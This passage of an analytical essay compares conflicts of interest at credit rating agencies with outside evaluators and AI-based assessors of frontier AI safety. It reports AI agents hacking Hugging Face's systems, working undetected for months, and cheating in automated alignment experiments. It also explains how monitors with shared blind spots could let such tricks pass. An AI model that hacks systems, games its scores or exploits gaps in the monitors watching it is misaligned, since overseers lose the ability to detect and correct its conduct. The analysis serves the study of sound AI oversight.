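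A senior tranche is supposed to survive losses in the pool, so some gap was to be expected. But the economists found that the extra risk should have affected tranches at every level fairly evenly. Market prices suggested that the loan downgrades were not too harsh, and the deals had not built up any extra cushion before the pandemic.

In August 2020, 8 per cent of AAA tranches could no longer withstand the level of defaults that S&P's model required, according to figures in the deals' reports. S&P had not downgraded any of them or placed them under review. Moody's had announced earlier that it would expect to downgrade 29.2 per cent of its Aaa tranches by one step if the credit risk of the underlying loans rose by 15 per cent. It had not downgraded any of the tranches whose loans had become that much riskier.

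The managers also made their deals look safer by selling lower-rated loans and buying loans that came due sooner, which have a lower default probability in the models. The shorter term can be misleading, because a manager who buys two three-year loans in a row is exposed for as long as one who buys a six-year loan. Griffin and Nickerson estimated how many AAA tranches would have failed S&P's test under different assumptions.

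| Assumption | AAA tranches failing in August 2020 |
|---|---|
| As reported | 8% |
| Managers had not shifted to shorter loans | 12.5% |
| S&P had kept its criteria from before 2019 | 13.4% |
| Managers had not sold riskier loans | 17.25% |

The last figure is the hardest to interpret. Selling a risky loan can make a deal safer, although managers usually had to accept a loss of principal or interest to do it. The agencies might also have had good reason to wait during a sudden shock that could have passed quickly, but they did not wait before downgrading the loans. The paper is a preprint, and its authors earn money as consultants on credit ratings. They say they cannot explain why the agencies set their models aside. They note a parallel in S&P's settlement with the Justice Department, in which S&P acknowledged that its executives had complained that it was reluctant to downgrade failing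 assets for fear of losing business.

A failure rate of 8 per cent in a severe recession is small compared with the errors of 2006. The average CLO in this sample was 60.6 per cent AAA, against a median of 73 per cent for the CDOs of corporate loans that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied. The agencies seem to require more protection against losses than they did before the crisis, but they do not seem more willing to act against their customers once a deal is sold.

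### Private ratings

The reforms mostly assumed that a rating would be public. Since then, investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system have taken over much of the lending to smaller companies, which is known as private credit. These lenders often use private letter ratings, whose recipients agree by contract not to disclose them widely (Structured Finance Association, *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows*, 2025). SEC staff reported in 2025 that many registered rating agencies had extended their work to these lenders and their funds.

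Keeping ratings private removes a check that worked tolerably well for corporate bonds. Outside analysts can't compare the rating with their own view of the company, and rival agencies can't point out when it is too generous. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a warning from the Bank for International Settlements that ratings of private loans might be "systemically" inflated. The *ESMA public response annex* (2026) lists this article among several on the dispute.

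Among the American companies that Fitch rates privately, the default rate rose from 3.6 per cent in 2023 to 8.1 per cent in 2024 and 9.2 per cent in 2025, according to GlobeSt's *Private Credit Defaults Surge to New High Fitch Reports* (2026). Among companies with annual earnings of $25 million or less, before interest, tax and similar charges, it was 15.8 per cent. Fitch counts a company that renegotiates its debts with its lenders as a default. These figures do not show that Fitch's grades were too high, because many defaults would be expected if most of these companies had low grades.

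KBRA (2026), formerly Kroll Bond Rating Agency, defended its private ratings by reporting that they were as stable as its public ones, with scores of 96.1 and 96 per cent on its own measure. But stable ratings are not necessarily accurate. An agency could make its ratings more stable by never downgrading anything, and its customers might prefer that.

Private credit ratings are also increasingly used to evaluate CLOs backed by loans to medium-sized companies, according to the Structured Finance Association. If an agency rates such a company too generously in a private letter, a CLO that relies on that rating will need a smaller cushion to qualify for AAA, and the investors who buy the AAA tranche may be unable to see the letter.

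## Outside evaluators chosen or paid by AI developers (2025–2026)

An investor who relies on a private rating letter has to trust a judgement that outsiders cannot check. The public is in a similar position with the most capable AI models, because much of the evidence about their safety is held by the companies that build them. Outside evaluators, who test a developer's models or review its safety claims, therefore do a kind of certification. So far developers have decided which evaluators get access, and in at least one case the developer is also paying the evaluator.

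Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings, where sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

### From promises to contracts

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that calls for independent evaluation but doesn't explain how it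 should work.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

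Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October because they feared for their trade secrets. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

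Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that Anthropic kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies do not really contradict the report, because a company can leave an evaluator's conclusions alone and still decide which supporting evidence is confidential, and a contract Reuters saw allowed a developer to do that.

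Anthropic announced firmer terms for METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was removed. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits.

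OpenAI named its first four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Most will study alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. The table lists the main arrangements at both companies.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access close to that of employees |
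| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Models, safeguards and alignment | More limited; still at an early stage |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Limited to a narrow task |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; interviews with approved employees |
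| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Records and saved versions of the model from that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with selected models and documents |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", in Goodfire's words |

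OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it hasn't approved. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

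Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi, a blogger who has followed the agreements closely, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. SEC examiners check at least whether the rating agencies follow their own practices and commitments.

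Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is an unusual right. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. By contrast, a rating agency's client could drop an unfavourable opinion without investors learning that it existed.

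### The California laws and the FRONTIER Act

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws regulate who may carry out an audit. Despite the headline, neither requires a developer to have one.

The first, AB 1405, creates a state register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may perform a "covered" audit, which assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to a law firm's summary on the legal commentary site Mondaq, the independence rules bar auditors from taking on work if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Auditors also may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially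 responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. The audit report must state its own limitations and include a signed compliance statement.

These rules deal with an auditor's other ties to a client, but apparently leave the client free to choose and pay the auditor. They also may not apply to much of evaluators' current work, since testing a model for dangerous behaviour is not necessarily an audit of compliance with California law.

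SB 813, the other law, creates a voluntary credential for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors, which the state will call independent verification organisations, must report each year on their methods and on any funding relevant to their independence. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, the fact that the developer had such an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version would have shielded developers from liability if they met a private organisation's standards, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Newsom signed the bill with the weaker provision after that essay described it as having failed.

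On 18 September Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires a state agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. It also sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for carrying out another section of the code, which it identifies only by number. The summary on Mondaq gives both May and December as the date for opening the register of auditors, but December is almost certainly right, because the order explicitly ties the May date to the verification organisations.

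The order also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November, and Newsom announced them two days later. The plan would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also consider assigning evaluators to developers itself. Evaluators would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, so developers could no longer keep that evidence from regulators by claiming confidentiality.

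None of this is law yet. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set national rules for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verification organisations. These organisations would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal officials.

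The bill as introduced would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside audits. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, released an outline of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force. The revised bill's full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control the new Congress but not the White House, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

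### Choosing the evaluator and the question

AI developers choose their evaluators much as arrangers chose rating agencies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners, who also report to an authority that can punish the bank.

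A developer with the right to approve each report before publication could do something like rating shopping by commissioning several small reviews and releasing only the flattering ones. The published record would be biased even if every reviewer was honest, as Skreta and Veldkamp showed for ratings. Anthropic keeps this right over the evaluators to which it gives the least access, but not over METR.

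A developer can also influence the result by choosing what an evaluator examines. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment in a developer's models. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one training run, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal. METR could assess that run perfectly and still learn little about OpenAI's other models. However, the run is OpenAI's largest, so OpenAI has not simply picked a harmless one.

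### Fees, access and the next invitation

METR has said it takes no funding from the companies developing the most advanced models (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). That removes the most obvious conflict of interest from the Hugging Face investigation.

Accenture's position is closer to a rating agency's. Its planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, and much of that could be wasted if developers stopped choosing it as an evaluator. It also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want them to trust the technology. But Accenture is very large and has many other clients, so although Anthropic's fees may matter a great deal to Faculty, the whole company hardly depends on them.

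The risk of losing access can put pressure on an evaluator even when the developer pays it nothing. Suppose an unpaid nonprofit values this year's access to a developer at 1 and, like the rating agency in the earlier example, values each later year at 0.9 times the year before. Permanent access from next year on is worth 9 today. If a blunt report raises the chance of losing that access by 10 percentage points, publishing it lowers the expected value of the nonprofit's future access by 0.9, or nearly a full year's worth.

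Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in".

The Hugging Face report is the best evidence that such concerns can affect what evaluators publish. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents had also shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. Readers cannot check that, but evaluators who wanted to hide these influences would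 be unlikely to describe them.

Some evaluators risk less than others by offending a developer. In an online discussion of outside risk assessments, Buck, a researcher at Redwood, says that losing its official relationships with developers would disappoint his organisation but not threaten its existence. A new evaluator hoping for more access is in a weaker position. SecureBio currently needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after its first review. Anthropic may have good security reasons to start cautiously with new partners, but SecureBio still has a reason to make a good impression.

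Employees who want to help evaluators may face pressure too. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi thinks they could discourage others from speaking to evaluators.

### A very small market

A dozen arrangers brought in most of the subprime mortgage deals that agencies rated. Evaluators of the most advanced AI models have even fewer potential clients, because only a handful of companies build such models. An evaluator that loses access to one of these companies can no longer study a large part of its field. According to Reuters, the developers have discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would make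 an evaluator's staff more dependent on their current host.

But developers also have few qualified evaluators to choose from. If the best-known ones all refused to work on poor terms, a developer that had promised outside scrutiny would find that promise hard to keep. The rating agencies showed in July 2010 how effective a joint refusal can be. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, including control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It also asks developers to give several evaluators the same access as their own safety staff. Yet four evaluators accepted less than the letter asks for from OpenAI in November. They may reasonably have preferred limited access to none, but a developer has little reason to offer more if it expects evaluators to accept what it offers.

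### What a favourable audit is worth

A favourable AI audit so far has little of the regulatory value that Partnoy saw in credit ratings. It may help a developer in a California court. Under Connecticut's pilot scheme, certification will help in court but won't provide complete protection. If California or Congress makes outside verification compulsory, licensed evaluators will be selling something that developers are required to have.

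Investors could make a clean audit even more valuable. The legal summary on Mondaq already advises them to ask more questions if an AI company has no audit record. Anthropic and OpenAI may soon sell shares to the public, and a fund manager who lost money on those shares could cite a clean audit in his defence, much as fund directors cite an investment-grade rating.

Bauer-Kahan believes strong requirements can stop developers from testing their models merely for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Evaluators may then find it harder to persuade those companies to make deeper changes. Both could be right if the law raises the minimum without encouraging anyone to exceed it, and such a law could still be worth its side effects.

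### Whether mistakes come to light

Anyone can test a publicly released model, so an evaluator that overlooks an obvious danger in one risks embarrassment. Investors in mortgage securities, by contrast, could seldom examine the underlying loans. This difference is one of the strongest reasons to expect concern for reputation to keep AI evaluators more careful than it kept rating agencies.

But embedded evaluators are there largely to examine what outsiders cannot test, such as unreleased models, training records and how a company uses AI internally. Transluce will not be able to publish its results on OpenAI's internal-only models, according to thezvi. Serious misbehaviour can also stay hidden. The State of California says in its executive order that AI agents had in some instances worked undetected for months to hack other companies. The disasters that evaluators most want to prevent may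 be so rare that an evaluator could miss the warning signs for years without anyone finding out, just as a lenient agency's AAA ratings could look sound for years.

An evaluator may not know what it has missed. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have relied on an incomplete record. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents.

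Buck distinguishes reports that publish their evidence from reports that draw public conclusions from private facts. Readers can dispute the reasoning in the first kind, but with the second they can only decide whether to trust the evaluator. He does not consider private evidence a fault in itself, since some of it is sensitive, and critics of the current contracts shouldn't either. But an embedded evaluator will often have to publish reports that rely on private evidence, which more closely resemble credit ratings.

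### Where the comparison weakens

AI evaluators don't issue a grade like AAA. They usually publish long reports with reservations, so a developer has no single cut-off to aim for, whereas an arranger could adjust a mortgage deal until it just qualified for the top grade. This may change because AB 1405 will require a signed compliance statement, and busy readers may read only that.

No study has yet compared an AI evaluator's own calculations with its published verdicts, as Griffin and Tang did for S&P. The evidence described here concerns pressure on evaluators and does not prove that any of them published a conclusion it did not believe. Rating agencies had charged issuers for decades before mortgage securities exposed the worst effects, while embedded evaluation is only a few months old.

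Philanthropic funding is another difference, but the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that it guarantees independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces money from wealthy investors in AI companies to charities, and from those charities to evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that funds work on AI safety among other causes. Staff also move between the AI companies, the charities and the evaluators. For instance, the head of the evaluator Guidelight previously advised OpenAI and worked for a charity that funds AI safety.

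Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for checks on them. He uses a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning of the staff's conflicts of interest. Curi reports a connection of this sort: one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended.

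These ties are a good reason to require disclosure, but it is less clear which way they would bias a report. A donor who owns shares in an AI company may want reassuring findings, while one who fears AI catastrophe may favour alarming ones. An issuer's fee, by contrast, always pushed a rating upward. Bak-Coleman's network documents the connections but does not show that they changed any findings. The field is so small that banning all former employees of AI companies would exclude many of the people best able to do the evaluations.

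### Paying from a common fund

The simplest way to break the financial link is to have developers pay into a common fund. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund and both select and pay the evaluators. Each of the top companies would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. Evaluators would move to a different developer after a set period. Siegel-Singh and Anthropic also support pooled funding.

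With a common fund, developers would no longer pay their evaluators directly, but evaluators would still need access from them. If contributions were voluntary, contributors could also threaten to leave when they disliked the findings. The fund's size is also a problem. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest an average of at least $400 million a year, several times what the largest contributor would have paid under the 2025 estimate. If most of the money still comes from direct contracts, evaluators will have more reason to please the developers than the fund.

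### Assigning evaluators

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Siegel-Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them and assign them to developers. Because developers would not choose their evaluators, they could not reward lenient ones with more work. The proposal resembles the Franken amendment for structured securities.

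The fee scheme would be voluntary, so the developers most in need of scrutiny might stay out. Coffee's objection that guaranteed work makes an agency complacent applies here too. With so few qualified evaluators, the clearinghouse might also keep sending the same ones to the same companies. Even so, evaluators would be less afraid of losing their place over a harsh report.

The clearinghouse would also have to be independent of politicians. Garcia and Siegel-Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is why they want private auditors to carry out the audits. Their concern looks well founded, because officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

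Others prefer that the government test models itself. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A government tester does not need a developer's business, and the law could guarantee its access to models. But a president who wanted a model released quickly, or wanted to punish a company, could still put pressure on the tester.

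### Making insurers bear the loss

The AI Frontiers essay recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would risk its own capital on its assessment of a developer's safety, so it would have more reason to be strict than an evaluator paid by the developer.

Insurance works best for losses the insurer can cover. Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $5 billion. An insurer with $10 billion of capital can lose only its capital, so its own expected loss is $100 million, or 2 per cent of the full expected loss. It will charge too little and demand too few precautions unless the state makes up the difference. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that AI risks are more systemic and global than those of the car industry, and that insurance would need clear liability laws.

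An insurer can also misjudge a risk, as AIG did with mortgage CDOs. Having capital at stake gives it a reason to look carefully, but doesn't make a new and poorly understood risk easy to measure.

### Licensing and levels of assurance

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University and a member of the California panel, developed the idea behind licensed verifiers. Under this approach, the government sets safety outcomes, and private regulators compete to check whether developers achieve them. Supporters say private regulators can keep up with the technology better than a government agency can. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their regulators, so the regulators might compete by being lenient.

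The threat of losing a licence could limit this. The SEC's recognition of rating agencies proved a weak safeguard, but California's proposal would at least let the state see unredacted findings and revoke a licence. The state may still find it hard to revoke one if only two or three firms can do the work and every developer is legally required to hire one of them. The panel also suggested funding public computing with a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors, which assumes that developers will keep paying auditors in some form.

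A more modest reform would make clear how thorough each audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, includes a scale of assurance levels for this purpose, and Buck thinks such a scale would make audits of different developers easy to compare. Readers could then distinguish a six-week review of selected documents from an investigation with nearly full access. But people might mistake a high assurance level for proof that a model is safe, when a very thorough audit may well conclude that the model is dangerous.

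Evaluators also need a policy for assessing developers that refuse them access. If they make their best guess about what they have not seen, a developer with something to hide gains by keeping it hidden. If they assume the worst, the developer can tell its staff that the evaluators do not know what they are talking about. AI Lab Watch, which assesses developers from public evidence, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed so little. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind then found the assessment less credible. An evaluator that does not need a developer's permission can judge it harshly, but often has to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

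## AI systems as assessors of AI safety (2025–2026)

An AI assessor is a model used to run, grade or interpret tests of an AI system's safety. METR and Redwood relied on AI agents at OpenAI because there was too much material for their staff, and AI developers increasingly do the same. An AI assessor earns no fee and has no market share to protect, so the most obvious reason for rating agencies' generosity doesn't apply to it. But the company whose product is being assessed may supply the assessor, write its instructions and decide which of its verdicts to publish.

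### Who uses the assessor

In the simplest case, a developer uses its own model to run or grade its safety tests. This is as if Citigroup had owned Moody's and used it to rate Citigroup's own mortgage deals. Much of this testing is ordinary quality control, and a developer gains little by fooling itself. The testing becomes certification when customers or regulators rely on the results.

An outside evaluator may also depend on a developer's model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI could summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive for auditors to see directly. If the developer's own model writes the summary, the auditors cannot tell what it left out. They could use a rival's model instead, but few developers would send their secrets through a competitor's servers. Auditors could avoid both problems by running an openly available model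 on the developer's premises, if one were good enough.

A developer could also ask an AI system to judge whether its successor is safe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors. People might then understand the new system less well than the old system did, and would be tempted to rely on the old system's judgment. AI had not reached that point by September 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area of AI research the company had measured.

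### What Anthropic's models already assess

That statement came with a new index of the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude carries out. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* On the scale Anthropic used, an AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic drew its evidence from Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models do the rating.

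It is hard to say whether Anthropic would want such a rating to err high or low, because a high figure may impress investors but may also alarm regulators. An issuer's interest was much simpler. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says outside evaluators will monitor figures like these.

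METR, an outside assessor, has examined a related question. It reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That doesn't confirm the 26 per cent, because a company can speed up without letting AI lead the work. Readers can't check METR's reasoning closely either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

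Asking employees may be no better than asking a model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and criticised its sample size, framing and broad questions. It also noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

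Anthropic also uses automated systems to watch its AI agents, a task closer to a safety judgement. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

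People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. According to Business Today, the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see roughly one in a million or fewer of all the transcripts it reads. The low numbers may mean that little goes wrong. But if the automated review underestimates a new kind of misbehaviour, examples of it won't reach the top 50, and no person will have a reason to look for them.

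### A model that does the research and checks it

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working with Anthropic, published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study that used one model at several stages. Its "automated alignment researchers" were agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to correct one fault, such as deception or flattery, in a smaller model, and trained that model for about half an hour. The agent then received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Across ten kinds of fault, the best methods improved the smaller models and also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

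A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code before each training run and rejected banned shortcuts. After the runs, another monitor searched the records for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed each suspicious case. It confirmed 39 cases in 1,601, or 2.4 per cent. S&P's rating and monitoring groups had also shared a model, but they had different analysts.

The 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that this system caught. If Opus 4.8 has a blind spot for some kind of trick, the agent could use that trick and the monitor could miss it for the same reason. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. But some of their safeguards do not depend on a model's judgement. The operating system kept the hidden test out of the agents' reach, and each agent had to describe its method in a document that nobody could change once the results were known.

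One experiment comes close to having a model judge its successor. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65 per cent on Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations and scores its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

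Petri, not Sonnet 5, scored the new model, but Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that score. In the earlier experiments on smaller models, the researchers used Petri only as a final test. A score that a researcher has spent 60 hours trying to raise is weaker evidence, for the same reason that a mortgage deal built to pass an agency's model may be weaker than its grade suggests. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten faults they measured and does not directly apply to overall safety.

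### Judges favour models like themselves

Earlier studies found that language models acting as judges prefer their own answers. The usual precaution is to use a different model as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether that is enough.

The study tested 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions, once with a list of possible answers and once without. The answer key for the multiple-choice version showed how accurate each model was and where it went wrong. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong from their own knowledge, without seeing the key.

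Two good models will often agree simply because both are usually right. If each gets 90 per cent of the questions right and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong 82 per cent of the time. Goel and colleagues therefore measured similarity as agreement beyond chance. In simplified form,

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models were in fact both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of the questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

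All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This was partly deserved, since good models resemble one another. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41 per cent against Llama's 51).

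*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where two models both get a question wrong. It uses published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by test scores.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if choosing at random | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

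Other things being equal, models from the same company shared more errors than models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Most of the excess agreement remained when the models came from different companies. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A developer that hires a competitor's model as an assessor may therefore get a less independent assessment than the separate ownership suggests.

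Kim and colleagues also used the strongest model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. The judges scored weaker models too high, especially those from their own company, and stronger models too low. To see how both can happen, suppose a judge gets 80 per cent of the questions right, and the ones it gets wrong are also hard for other models. A weaker model gets 60 per cent right, including none of the hard ones, but gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60 per cent of those. The judge will give it 72 per cent. If a stronger model gets 95 per cent right and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60 per cent of the rest, it will receive only 83 per cent, because the judge marks its correct answers wrong on the questions the judge got wrong.

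An older model judging a more capable successor might therefore underrate the successor's knowledge. This does little for safety, because the judge would still approve any mistake both models make.

Both studies also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Errors in the answer keys may explain part of this trend, since good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. The studies also used models that are now well over a year old, and answering exam questions is very different from judging whether a system will deceive its users. The studies are good evidence that different models can share errors, but how often current models make the same mistakes about safety is still largely unknown.

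### What three clean reports are worth

Shared errors matter most when a developer uses several assessors and is reassured when they agree. Suppose three AI assessors each miss a certain kind of fault 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose each assessor still misses the fault 10 per cent of the time, but a shared cause, such as a gap in all their training data, makes all three miss it together 8 per cent of the time.

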